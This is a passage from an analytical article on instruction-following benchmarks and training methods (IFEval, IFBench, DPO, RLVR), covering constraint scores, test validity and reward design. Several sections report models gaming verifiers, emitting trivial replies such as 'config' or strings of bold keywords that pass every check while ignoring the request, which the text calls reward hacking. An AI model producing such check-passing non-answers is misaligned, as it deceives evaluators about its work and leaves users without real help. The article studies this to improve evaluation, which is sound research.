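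When Anand and Chattaraj increased the number of instructions in a prompt from one to twenty, the share followed fell from about 96 per cent to 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 20 per cent for GPT-5-mini. They did not screen these prompts for impossible combinations, arguing that nobody screens real prompts. Requiring JSON rules out nine of their other instructions, and one instruction sets a maximum of 50 words while another sets a minimum of 150. Of the 231 ways to choose twenty instructions from 22, at least 229 therefore include an impossible pair. Even a perfect model would almost never follow every instruction in a prompt of that length, so part of the decline comes from the test itself.

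Independence fails in a third way when a model tries the same prompt again. If attempts were independent and each had probability p of full compliance, at least one of n attempts would comply with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a prompt as passed if any attempt complied. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, but the formula predicted 51 to 54. The models repeated the same mistakes even though nearly all their replies were worded differently.

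### Other wordings of the same request

A high score on fixed prompts doesn't show whether a model will still comply when a user phrases the request differently. Dong and colleagues tested this with IFEval++, their extension of IFEval. It has 541 test cases, each with the original prompt and nine variants. Three variants reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Three add another instruction, which the checker ignores. Three change a value in the constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or change the task if the constraint has no value to change.

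A model gets credit for a case only if it passes every prompt in it:

reliable@k = 1 if all k outputs pass, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark reports the average over all cases. A case counts only if the model passes every prompt in it, just as the all-constraints score counts a response only if it meets every constraint. GPT-5 did best, with 95.9 per cent accuracy on the original prompts and 78.4 per cent on reliable@10, a fall of 17.5 percentage points, or 18.3 per cent of the original score. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0 to 22.2 per cent. Rankings also changed, with Gemma-3-IT-27B rising from seventeenth to seventh among the open models.

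Some of the fall comes from requiring a model to pass all ten prompts, rather than from sensitivity to wording. Reliable@10 can't exceed accuracy on the originals, because the original is one of the ten prompts. If GPT-5 had a 95.9 per cent chance of passing each prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in only 66 per cent of cases. Its actual result is better than that, so its failures cluster in particular cases, some of which may be flawed test items. Comparing average accuracy on the variants with accuracy on the originals would measure how much wording matters.

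GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rewordings in 90.4 per cent of cases. When the three variants changed the constraints or task instead, it passed all four prompts in 88.7 per cent of cases, and when they added instructions, it did so in 86.5 per cent. Each figure is based on four prompts per case, so having to pass every prompt lowers all three similarly. Rewording seems to cause the fewest failures of the three types of change, at least for this model.

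Small changes to the number in a constraint can greatly affect whether weaker models follow it. In a pilot test, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail many prompts, even though the new limit is looser.

### Other types of constraint

IFEval++ keeps IFEval's 25 types of constraint. To test whether good scores carry over to new types, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. IFBench has 58 new types, one of which requires two statements for every question. The researchers wrote some of the constraints themselves and collected others from people who had tried them on chatbots, keeping only those that a Python function could easily check. They attached the constraints to 300 real user prompts that had never been published,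 so that models could not have trained on them, and people checked that each prompt and constraint made sense together.

Models as small as two billion parameters were scoring above 80 per cent on IFEval by then, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 on IFBench, which uses new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular constraints rather than a general skill. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the new constraints were also meant to be challenging. For example, keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions is harder than leaving out commas, even without practice at either.

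Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained models by rewarding outputs that passed the checks, using 29 types of constraint that appear in neither benchmark, and then added between five and 25 of IFEval's types. Including all 25 gave the best IFEval scores but made less difference on IFBench. Even within IFEval's types, performance depended on the range of values used in training. Models trained on sentence limits of 20 to 40 did worse on limits of one to 20 than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, or better.

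Some of the skill carries over. Training an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, on both sets of constraints raised its score from 81.1 to 92.2 per cent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent on IFBench. These scores do not measure whether its answers remained good. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt also helped, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

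Scores on IFBench have since risen a great deal. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3, at its medium reasoning setting, first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9. Artificial Analysis runs 294 prompts five times each, checks the replies with rules, and averages the results of single attempts. By default it sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page, a prompt counts as passed only if the reply meets every constraint in it, but failures compound little because each prompt has only one or two constraints.

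First and second place differ by about one prompt out of 294. A score near 83 per cent has a margin of error of roughly four points either way if the prompts are treated as a sample from a larger population, and repeating the same prompts doesn't reduce this sampling error. In a June announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its general index because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. On that index, MiniMax-M3 scored 44 and the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so a high rank on IFBench is weak evidence of general ability.

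IFBench's 58 constraint types are also no longer new. The code has been public since 2025, so developers can train on the same constraints or close imitations. An 83 per cent score in 2026 may reflect a general skill, practice on these types, or both. Measuring how well a model handles unfamiliar constraints would now require a new, unpublished set.

### What a score can predict

A correct check shows whether one output meets one constraint, without any statistics. Any claim about future outputs depends on how closely the test resembles the intended use.

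Suppose a company will use the board prompt, word for word, on thousands of reports. Its developers need to run the prompt on a sample of similar reports, with the same model settings the company will use, and measure the share of outputs that meet all three hard constraints. They don't need to know how the model handles rewordings or acrostics. If all 100 outputs in a random sample pass, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.3 per cent, they would need about 1,000 outputs without a failure. If they add a fourth constraint, they need to test again, because it may also make the others harder to meet.

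A company that lets customers write their own requests needs broader evidence, including how the model handles rewordings. It can test variants of real customers' prompts and report both the average pass rate and the share of requests for which the model passes on every variant. A model that fails 5 per cent of variants at random has the same average pass rate as one that fails every variant of 5 per cent of requests, but customers using the second model can't fix the failures by rephrasing.

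Predictions about new types of constraint are the weakest. The pass rate for banned words barely predicts the pass rate for sentence counts, even for the same models on the same benchmark. IFBench shows that skill can transfer to types a model hasn't practised, but the amount varies, and an overall percentage doesn't show which types it will transfer to. If customers often ask for something no benchmark covers, such as putting every cost in both euros and dollars, the company should write a checker for it and measure it directly.

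## Passing every check without answering the request

A response can satisfy a constraint without giving the user anything useful. An empty output meets a ban on commas, and a bare list of the required keywords meets a requirement to include them. In the board example, a model could reply `{"summary": "Yes. Yes. Yes."}` and pass all three hard constraints.

An empty output satisfies every ban and upper limit, so adding more of them never excludes it. Minimum lengths and required words exclude it, but filler satisfies those. A developer can reject empty outputs with one line of code, but a single word may then pass.

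Language models do produce outputs that pass every check without answering the request. Pyatkin and colleagues print a reply to a word problem that asks how far a flower shop should cut the price of a pot to make the most profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four keywords including "shoulder", and the word "interview" at least five times. The reply just repeats the required words in bold, over and over. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a small model was asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, and its entire reply was "config". In both cases the researchers had trained the model to pass checks of this kind, which may encourage such replies.

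### Constraint scores and answer quality on IFBench

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same failure in frontier models, the most capable ones available. They ran the models on IFBench and used a program to measure constraint satisfaction under the loose rule. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each reply answered the request, and the researchers averaged the ratings. For comparison, they also gave models the requests without the constraints.

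All the models in this comparison answered well when given the request alone, and all did worse when the constraint was added. Quality fell most in the models with the highest constraint scores.

When DeepSeek V4 Pro was given one request on its own, it wrote a substantive explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This passed IFBench's check, but the judges rated it 2.00. Testing the model's ability to answer the question and its ability to satisfy the constraint separately would not have revealed that it failed to do both in one reply.

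One reply doesn't show how common such failures are. The fall in average quality is better evidence, although the average would also fall if many answers got slightly worse and none failed completely.

### The argument against constraint scores

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people can mistake a high constraint score for a strong ability to follow instructions. Written out, the argument has four premises:

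1. Following an instruction means fulfilling the request as well as satisfying the constraints.
2. A constraint score gives full credit to outputs that ignore the request.
3. Models produce such outputs often enough to matter.
4. Some models do so more than others, so the scores can rank models wrongly.

If all four are true, constraint scores are not a valid measure of instruction-following. "Valid" is a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, defines construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. This includes content validity, which requires the test to cover all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure.

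Pyatkin and colleagues define the model's job in IFBench as performing a task while following constraints, but for most prompts their programs check only the constraints. By that definition, the benchmark falls short on content validity regardless of how models respond.

Whether constraint scores mislead anyone in practice depends on how often each model neglects the request. If every model did so at the same low rate, the scores would still rank them correctly.

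*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that the order is about right. It tested 14 models on two sets of tasks, most of them conversations. In one set, programs check format constraints taken from IFBench. In the other, LLM judges do most of the checking, on requirements such as tone, audience and scope. The models' rankings on the two sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on the format constraints and Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the judged requirements, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked sixth on the format constraints and third on the judged requirements.

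This is compatible with what Yoon and colleagues found. The 14 models range from a Qwen model with four billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and across a range that wide, stronger models do better on almost any test. Frontier models differ less in ability, so how each model balances the request against the constraint affects the ranking more. A company could probably rely on constraint scores to choose between a weak model and a strong one, but not to choose among the top five.

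The two sets also contain different tasks, so the judged set doesn't show whether a model would still have answered properly if, for example, it also had to include exactly five numbers. Xu and colleagues kept a format task only if a strong model satisfied all its constraints in at least one of up to eight replies. Programs decided which replies passed, so this selection shows that the constraints are compatible, but not that any passing reply helped the user.

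### Constraints that make any answer worse

One objection to the IFBench results is that some constraints must lower the quality of any answer. The judges rated each reply against the request without seeing the constraint. Their instructions listed depth and creativity among the criteria, so a reply that kept to a tight word limit could lose points for being short.

Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The best such sentence is unlikely to be the best summary. They checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could fulfil the request or the constraint but not both. Yet at least two of IFBench's 58 constraint types require a reply that deserves the lowest rating as an answer. One tells the model to repeat the request with its first word changed "and do not answer the actual request!",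 and another tells it to output a given sentence and ignore everything else.

Xu and colleagues marked six constraints that leave no room for any other content. If such constraints appeared in a tenth of the prompts and each lowered quality by eight points, a model that always obeyed would lose 0.8 points on average despite doing nothing wrong.

The same effect could produce the link between high constraint scores and low quality. Suppose two models would both score 9 points for quality without constraints, and following a constraint always lowers the score by two points. A model that follows constraints 80 per cent of the time averages 7.4, and one that follows them 40 per cent of the time averages 8.2. The first model scores lower only because it follows constraints more often.

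The link alone therefore doesn't show that models neglect requests unnecessarily. The individual replies are better evidence of that. An explanation containing exactly five numbers is not hard to write. In another of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the user asks for definitions of four musical terms in a list that uses "!?!?" instead of bullet points. One version of a small model put "!?!?" before each term but gave no definitions. Its reply passed the check and got a rating of 1. A differently trained version defined each term, passed the same check and got a 6.

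Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, removed the objection by design. They took problems that a model had already solved and extracted five constraints from its own correct answer, such as its length or a word it contained. They then posed the problem again with those constraints attached. The earlier answer was both correct and compliant, so the constraints did not rule out a correct answer. (In a manual check, 195 of 200 constraints did match the answer they came from.)

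Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 97 per cent of the maths problems, 93 per cent of the programming tasks and 85 per cent of the questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved only 51 per cent of the programming tasks it had solved before. In a separate test, eight models had to include one to 16 keywords in their solutions to maths problems. On average they satisfied over 94 per cent of the constraints but solved only 84 per cent of the problems.

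These figures overstate the harm that constraints do. Qi and colleagues also reworded the maths problems at greater length without adding constraints. Six models solved about 95 per cent of these on average, compared with about 89 per cent when the constraints were attached. Roughly half of the failures with constraints might therefore have happened after any change to the prompt. Some of the others were correct solutions that the answer-matching program didn't recognise, for example because the units were missing. Impossible constraints can't explain the smaller effect that remains.

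The experiment also helps answer the objection that the quality ratings are themselves soft judgements. Using LLM judges as evidence against program-checked scores is a little awkward, since Zhou and colleagues built IFEval to avoid depending on judges. Xu and colleagues found that the choice of judge shifted a model's score by about seven percentage points on average, though it hardly changed the ranking. Small differences in quality between frontier models should therefore be treated with caution. But a judge doesn't need to be precise to tell an explanation from "No. 0 1 2 3 4", and Qi and colleagues found a similar gap using known answers and unit tests.

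### What a benchmark claims to measure

A benchmark's designers can also reply that they meant to measure only compliance with constraints. Artificial Analysis describes IFBench, fairly accurately, as a test of how well models follow specific output requirements. Pyatkin and colleagues list their exclusive focus on verifiable constraints as a limitation. On this view the scores are fine, and the mistake is reading "instruction-following" in its everyday sense.

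Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state a benchmark's scope, acknowledge what it leaves out, and measure the components of a composite ability separately. An instruction-following benchmark would meet most of these recommendations by calling its result a "constraint score" and publishing a quality score for the same outputs.

However, trivial outputs weaken the narrower claim too, because leaving out the answer makes many constraints easier to satisfy. A one-word reply can't break a limit of five uses per word, but a 400-word explanation probably will, through "the" alone, unless the model plans around it. The model that replied "config" has not shown that it can satisfy the constraint in a real explanation, which is what a user needs. A constraint score can therefore overstate even how well a model follows constraints, unless something also checks that the reply attempts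 the request.

The argument shows that constraint scores alone are not enough to rank frontier models as instruction-followers. The scores still have some value, since a model that often breaks explicit constraints is certainly not following its instructions.

### Treating the request as one more constraint

A natural fix is to add the request to the list of constraints, as Yang and colleagues do in their formula. An output then has to summarise the report as well as contain three sentences, so "Yes. Yes. Yes." fails. But the added constraint is hard to check.

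Programs can check requests that have a known answer. In the flower-shop problem, the shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and it sells 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. If it cuts the price by x yuan, its daily profit is (40 − x)(20 + 25x), which reaches a maximum of 10,404 yuan at x = 19.6. A program that checked for those two numbers would have rejected the string of bold keywords.

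A few IFBench prompts allow only one correct list, such as the prompt to count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7. In these cases the request and the constraint are the same, so a reply can't satisfy one while ignoring the other.

Unit tests for programming tasks run the model's code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *CIFE* (2025), a benchmark that adds constraints to programming tasks, reports both scores for adherence alone and a joint score for correctness and adherence.

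Even these checks may cover only part of the request. A reply of "19.6, 10,404" followed by the bold keywords would pass, which is fine if the user needed the figures but not if they wanted to learn the method. Similarly, unit tests check code only on the inputs that somebody thought to include.

A request for a good summary has no answer key. Suppose, as before, that the report says sales fell 4 per cent, one factory closed and the directors expect a recovery. A developer might require the words "sales", "factory" and "recovery", but then "Sales. Factory. Recovery." passes. Requiring the phrase "fell 4 per cent" excludes that output, but also excludes a good summary that says "dropped 4 per cent". Each added requirement blocks one kind of bad output, may block some good ones, and leaves others that nobody has thought of. A person or an LLM judge therefore has to read the summary to decide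 whether it is good.

Detailed criteria and judges can also miss serious errors. In its version of a legal-work benchmark, Artificial Analysis has three judges grade each document against a list of criteria. The current version also checks documents against their sources and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination (an invented claim that matters), even if it passes every criterion.

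### Necessary and sufficient checks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained*, a paper on evaluating personalised replies, define exactly what a set of constraints needs if it is to stand in for everything the user wants. Let G be the set of outputs that the user would accept, and C the set of constraints that the evaluator checks. Then:

- A constraint is **necessary** if every output in G satisfies it.
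- The constraints in C are **jointly sufficient** if every output that satisfies all of them is in G.

Accurate checking never rejects an acceptable output if every constraint is necessary, and never accepts an unacceptable one if the constraints are jointly sufficient. An evaluator can test necessity one constraint at a time, but sufficiency depends on the whole set, and leaving out a single constraint can let unacceptable outputs pass.

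If the user meant them literally, each of the three hard constraints in the board example is necessary. A four-sentence summary is not what the user asked for, however well it reads. But a response can meet all three constraints without answering the request, as "Yes. Yes. Yes." does. Adding a perfect test of tone would not fix this, because a polished paragraph about some other company could still pass every check.

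Li and colleagues use counterexamples to search for missing constraints. A language model writes a reply that satisfies every constraint on the list but goes against what the user wants. If a judge rejects the reply, the list is incomplete, and the model proposes up to three additions. To test whether a constraint is necessary, they use a reply that breaks it and satisfies the rest. If the judge accepts that reply, they delete the constraint.

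A developer can do much the same by hand, by writing the lowest-effort output that would pass and asking whether the user would accept it, which takes a few seconds for the board prompt.

Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that the list of criteria is complete. Li and colleagues used their method to audit PREF, an existing system that writes a list of criteria for each request. On a test of whether replies respect a user's stated preference, PREF had accepted every reply that a model wrote without being given the preference. The audit deleted about 1.5 of the 5.1 criteria per request but added only 0.05, and PREF still accepted 89 per cent of those replies. Bad replies could also pass because the pass mark was only 0.5, so a reply could violate the criterion that mattered and make up for it by being well written in general.

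If every constraint is necessary and the verifier makes no errors, the share of outputs that pass every check is an upper limit on the share that fully comply with the instruction. Knowing how many outputs fulfil the request adds a lower limit. If 83 per cent of outputs pass every check and 90 per cent fulfil the request, between 73 and 83 per cent do both. Finding the exact share requires grading the same outputs on both counts.

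## Constraint satisfaction compared with preference optimisation

A verifier can test whether an output complies, but developers have to train the model to make compliant outputs more common. For open-ended writing, they usually do this by preference optimisation. People, or a model that stands in for them, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones. These comparisons can cover qualities that no program can check, such as tone and clarity. But they record only which answer is better, and the better answer may still break the user's instructions.

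### A ranking has no pass mark

Most preference optimisation uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a reward r, a number for how good it is. The chance that a judge prefers output a to output b is then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The chance that one output is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each output is preferred half the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101, so no number of comparisons can show where on the scale acceptable outputs begin.

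Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words. One output explains clearly why sales fell but uses 130 words, and another lists the figures in 95. Many readers would prefer the first, although only the second is within the limit. A developer could tell the judges to enforce the limit, and they would then choose the second. But if the two outputs had 130 and 160 words, the judges would still have to pick one, and the training data would record it as the winner just as if it had met the limit.

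Su and colleagues tried to test their verifier, NSVIF, with data from LLMBar, an existing benchmark in which an LLM judge sees two outputs for each instruction and picks the one that follows it better. They found LLMBar unreliable for this purpose because a preferred output may still violate constraints, and a less preferred one may satisfy them all. Their own benchmark, VIFBench, therefore labels each output separately. LLMBar can still measure whether a judge ranks outputs well, but a judge with a perfect score on it might be unable to tell whether a single output complies.

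If every pair placed a compliant output above a violating one, the rewards would separate the two groups, but only within each prompt. The dividing line might be at 5 for one prompt and −3 for another, since adding the same number to all the rewards for one prompt changes none of its comparisons. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on training models from spoken or written feedback, includes such a constant in its reward and notes that it has no effect on the optimal policy. (A policy is a model viewed as a set of probabilities for its possible outputs.)

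### How DPO learns from comparisons

The older way to train on preferences has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which predicts r for any output, to the comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

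average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy from before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities in π have moved from those in π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. For a prompt x, the best possible policy gives each output y the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to statistical physics and control theory, and describes how researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

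Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Two outputs for the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

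This loss can fall even while the preferred output becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, halving the probability of y⁺ and cutting the probability of y⁻ to a thousandth of its value lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.43. The lost probability goes to outputs that nobody compared, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those outputs comply.

### What a pass/fail reward does

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a score from a program, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses how the KL penalty works with such a reward.

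Let p be the share of the reference model's outputs for a prompt that pass. The formula for π* multiplies the probability of each passing output by e^(1/β) and that of each failing output by e⁰, which is 1. Before division by Z, the passing outputs therefore have a total weight of p·e^(1/β) and the failing ones 1 − p, so

P(pass) = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

| Pass rate before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
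|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.9999 |
| p = 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.96 |

Lowering β raises the pass rate, but any β above zero leaves some probability on every failing output the reference model could write. Even in the best cell of the table, about one output in 9,400 fails. Many developers would accept that rate, but they would still have to run the verifier on a particular output to know whether it passes.

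A developer can also use the verifier without training the model, by regenerating each output until it passes and only then showing it to the user. This takes 3.3 attempts on average if 30 per cent of outputs pass, but 1,000 if only one in 1,000 does, and training is then far more attractive.

Sampling until an output passes produces what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to passing outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The best policy approaches this model as β approaches zero. If nine tenths of the passing summaries were good before training, the same share would be good afterwards. In theory, a pass/fail reward therefore doesn't favour "Yes. Yes. Yes." over a proper three-sentence summary.

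In practice, training can produce a policy other than the filtered model. With no KL penalty, every policy that always passes gets the same reward, including one that repeats a single passing output. A small penalty breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model, but a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, so training can only reach an imperfect alternative. Dymetman gives a toy example with five possible outputs, three of which pass. One policy stays close to the filtered model and passes 93 per cent of the time. Another passes 98 per cent of the time but gives the same output in 88 per cent of cases. Calculating the objective for both shows that the repetitive policy scores higher once β is below about 0.06.

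Most RLVR experiments on instruction-following use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the resulting pass rate. The difference in reward between a pass and a fail grows from 1 to about 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is never less than 2. With p = 0.3 and β = 0.5, one ideal round of GRPO would raise the pass rate to 0.97 instead of 0.76, and later rounds would raise it further. But if every output in a group fails, all the rewards equal the average and the group provides no information about how to pass.

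These formulas assume that training finds the best policy for the prompt being tested. Yoon and colleagues trained with β = 0.001, a value at which the formulas predict almost no failures, but their models still failed more than half of IFBench's prompts. IFBench uses constraints that the models were not trained on, a case the formulas don't cover.

When a prompt has several constraints, the developer can reward only outputs that meet all of them, or reward the share of constraints met. In theory, the all-or-nothing reward produces full compliance more often. For example, if a model meets each of three independent constraints 67 per cent of the time before training, 30 per cent of its outputs meet all three. With β = 0.1, the all-or-nothing reward raises full compliance to 99.99 per cent. The averaged reward raises it to about 95 per cent, because each constraint is worth only a third of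 a point.

Zhang and colleagues tried both options on three small models and found the opposite on IFBench, where all three models did better with the averaged reward, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. A weak model may almost never meet every constraint, so an all-or-nothing reward often gives it nothing to learn from. The averaged reward also has a weakness, which they call ambiguity. In the board example, a valid JSON summary that has four sentences and another that has three but mentions the "crisis" both meet two of the three hard constraints, so they get the same reward even though they need different corrections.

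### RLVR and DPO on the same prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues compared RLVR with DPO using the same prompts, constraints and verification functions. To make pairs for DPO, they collected answers from five open models to prompts with up to five constraints. In each pair, the preferred answer met every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one. This gave 31,751 prompts, on which they trained versions of Tülu 3 8B. One version had previously learned only from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the other had also had general DPO training. The scores are for strict checking:

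| Starting model | Benchmark | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | IFEval | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning and general DPO | IFEval | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| Fine-tuning and general DPO | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

RLVR did better than DPO in all four comparisons. It had a clear lead of about nine or ten points on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data. On IFBench, which tests constraint types absent from the training data, the stronger starting model gained only 1.3 points more from RLVR than from DPO. That is about four of the 300 prompts, well within sampling error, so the experiment does not settle whether RLVR is better on new types of constraint.

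The two methods also learned from different outputs. DPO used a fixed set of answers written by other models, whereas GRPO kept sampling new answers from the model being trained as it improved. Difficult prompts rarely produced a pair for the fixed set, because the five models met every constraint in only 6 to 26 per cent of cases, mostly on the same easy prompts. Of these fully compliant cases, 54 per cent had a single constraint and 2 per cent had five.

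Better preference pairs can make DPO much more effective. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* describes a method that starts by changing one constraint in an instruction. The set of outputs that satisfy the new instruction may contain the original set, lie inside it, partly overlap it or share nothing with it. For example, if "at most 50 words" becomes "at most 100 words", an 80-word answer can serve as a rejected answer to the original instruction and a preferred answer to the new one. A language model writes a function for each constraint to check which answers satisfy it, and each function must pass at least five of six test cases.

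DPO on these pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on held-out IFEval prompts from 71.2 to 90.7 per cent, while ordinary pairs of passing and failing answers raised it only to 75.7 per cent. The training instructions came from the rest of IFEval, so this result is again for familiar constraints, and the test set had just 108 prompts. On IFBench, the same model's score rose from 26.5 to 32.0 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues built their DPO pairs without a verifier, using GPT-5's answers as preferred and Qwen2.5-7B's as rejected, on the reasonable assumption that GPT-5 writes better answers. DPO on these pairs lowered the IFBench scores of all three models by 0.3 to 2.0 points, whereas RLVR with the averaged reward raised them by 2.8 to 7.0. On FollowBench, where a judge also grades style, DPO beat both forms of RLVR on two of the three models. A stronger model's answers are useful for teaching style,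 but they may differ from a weaker model's in many ways unrelated to a constraint such as a word limit.

### When constraint rewards reduce quality

Pyatkin and colleagues' main RLVR model, also based on Tülu 3 8B, became much better at satisfying constraints but worse at general answers. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The researchers describe RLVR as slightly harming other results. That description fits the tests of mathematics and general knowledge, where the model lost about one to two points, but seems too mild for AlpacaEval 2, where it lost more than a third of its score.

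Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when training raises the reward but makes the model worse at what the reward was supposed to measure. According to Mroueh, researchers generally consider verifiable rewards less vulnerable to it than learned reward models, but earlier work on Tülu 3 had found it in constraint training with a weak KL penalty.

Yoon and colleagues measured the effect in five settings: Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without extended reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. On IFBench, RLVR raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 44.93 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10 against the request alone, and the average rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Compliance rose most and quality fell most for constraints on individual words, where answers also became much shorter.

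Some of this loss might be unavoidable, since a constraint can make even the best possible answer worse. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model's answer passed both before and after training. If training had led to the filtered model, quality on these prompts should have stayed the same on average, because the original passing answers were already samples from the filtered model. The fall suggests that training damaged answers that needed no correction, much as Dymetman's analysis of imperfect models would lead one to expect. (The argument is indirect, because the analysis concerns prompts used in training and IFBench's prompts were new.)

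The same pattern appears in released models. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of models from the open OLMo 3 family, one trained with DPO and the other further trained with RLVR. In all three pairs, the RLVR model met the constraints on more prompts but gave worse answers to the requests. The RLVR training also included other tasks, so constraint rewards may not be the only cause.

### Adding a preference reward

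Pyatkin and colleagues tried to restore quality by combining the verifier's reward, V, with a score, S, from a general reward model trained on preferences:

- If V is above 0 and S is above 7, the final reward is V + 1.
- If V is above 0 and S is 7 or less, the final reward is V − 0.5.
- If V is 0 or less, the final reward is V.

With a single constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that passes gets 2, a poor answer that passes gets 0.5, and any answer that fails gets 0. An answer that met the constraint by just repeating bold keywords would therefore score higher than an excellent answer that broke it, but lower than an excellent answer that met it.

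With several constraints, the ranking can change so that training favours an answer that breaks one of them. If each of three constraints is worth 1 point, a good answer that meets two of them gets 3, while a poor answer that meets all three gets 2.5. Many users would also prefer the good answer, but a program that needs valid JSON can't use an answer that breaks that constraint, however good it is otherwise. Using a threshold of 7 also treats preference scores as if they had a fixed scale, which can't be derived from the comparisons used to produce them. Pyatkin and colleagues chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score.

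The combined reward brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, close to the original 33.5. It also gave up much of the gain in compliance:

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The IFBench score fell by 14.6 points, after RLVR had raised it by 19.1. Shorter training may explain part of the difference, since the combined model trained for 1,100 steps and the group's runs typically lasted about 2,000. One set of weights is not enough to show that compliance and quality always trade off this steeply.

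### Correcting the reward with likelihood

Yoon and colleagues wanted to protect quality without a second reward model. They begin with Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The last term is the same for every response. The first term on the right concerns whether the response meets the constraints, and a verifier can stand in for it. The verifier's reward omits the second term, log p(y | x), which measures how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone. For example, "config" is a very unlikely answer to a request to explain a function, but the verifier's reward doesn't reflect that.

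The KL penalty partly makes up for this omission by discouraging outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. But a penalty strong enough to protect quality also limited gains in constraint satisfaction. For Qwen3-1.7B without extended reasoning, β = 0.05 kept quality at its original 3.98 but raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.22 to 23.00 per cent.

Rewarding likelihood directly also failed. The model learned to write long, repetitive text because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell to 1.91.

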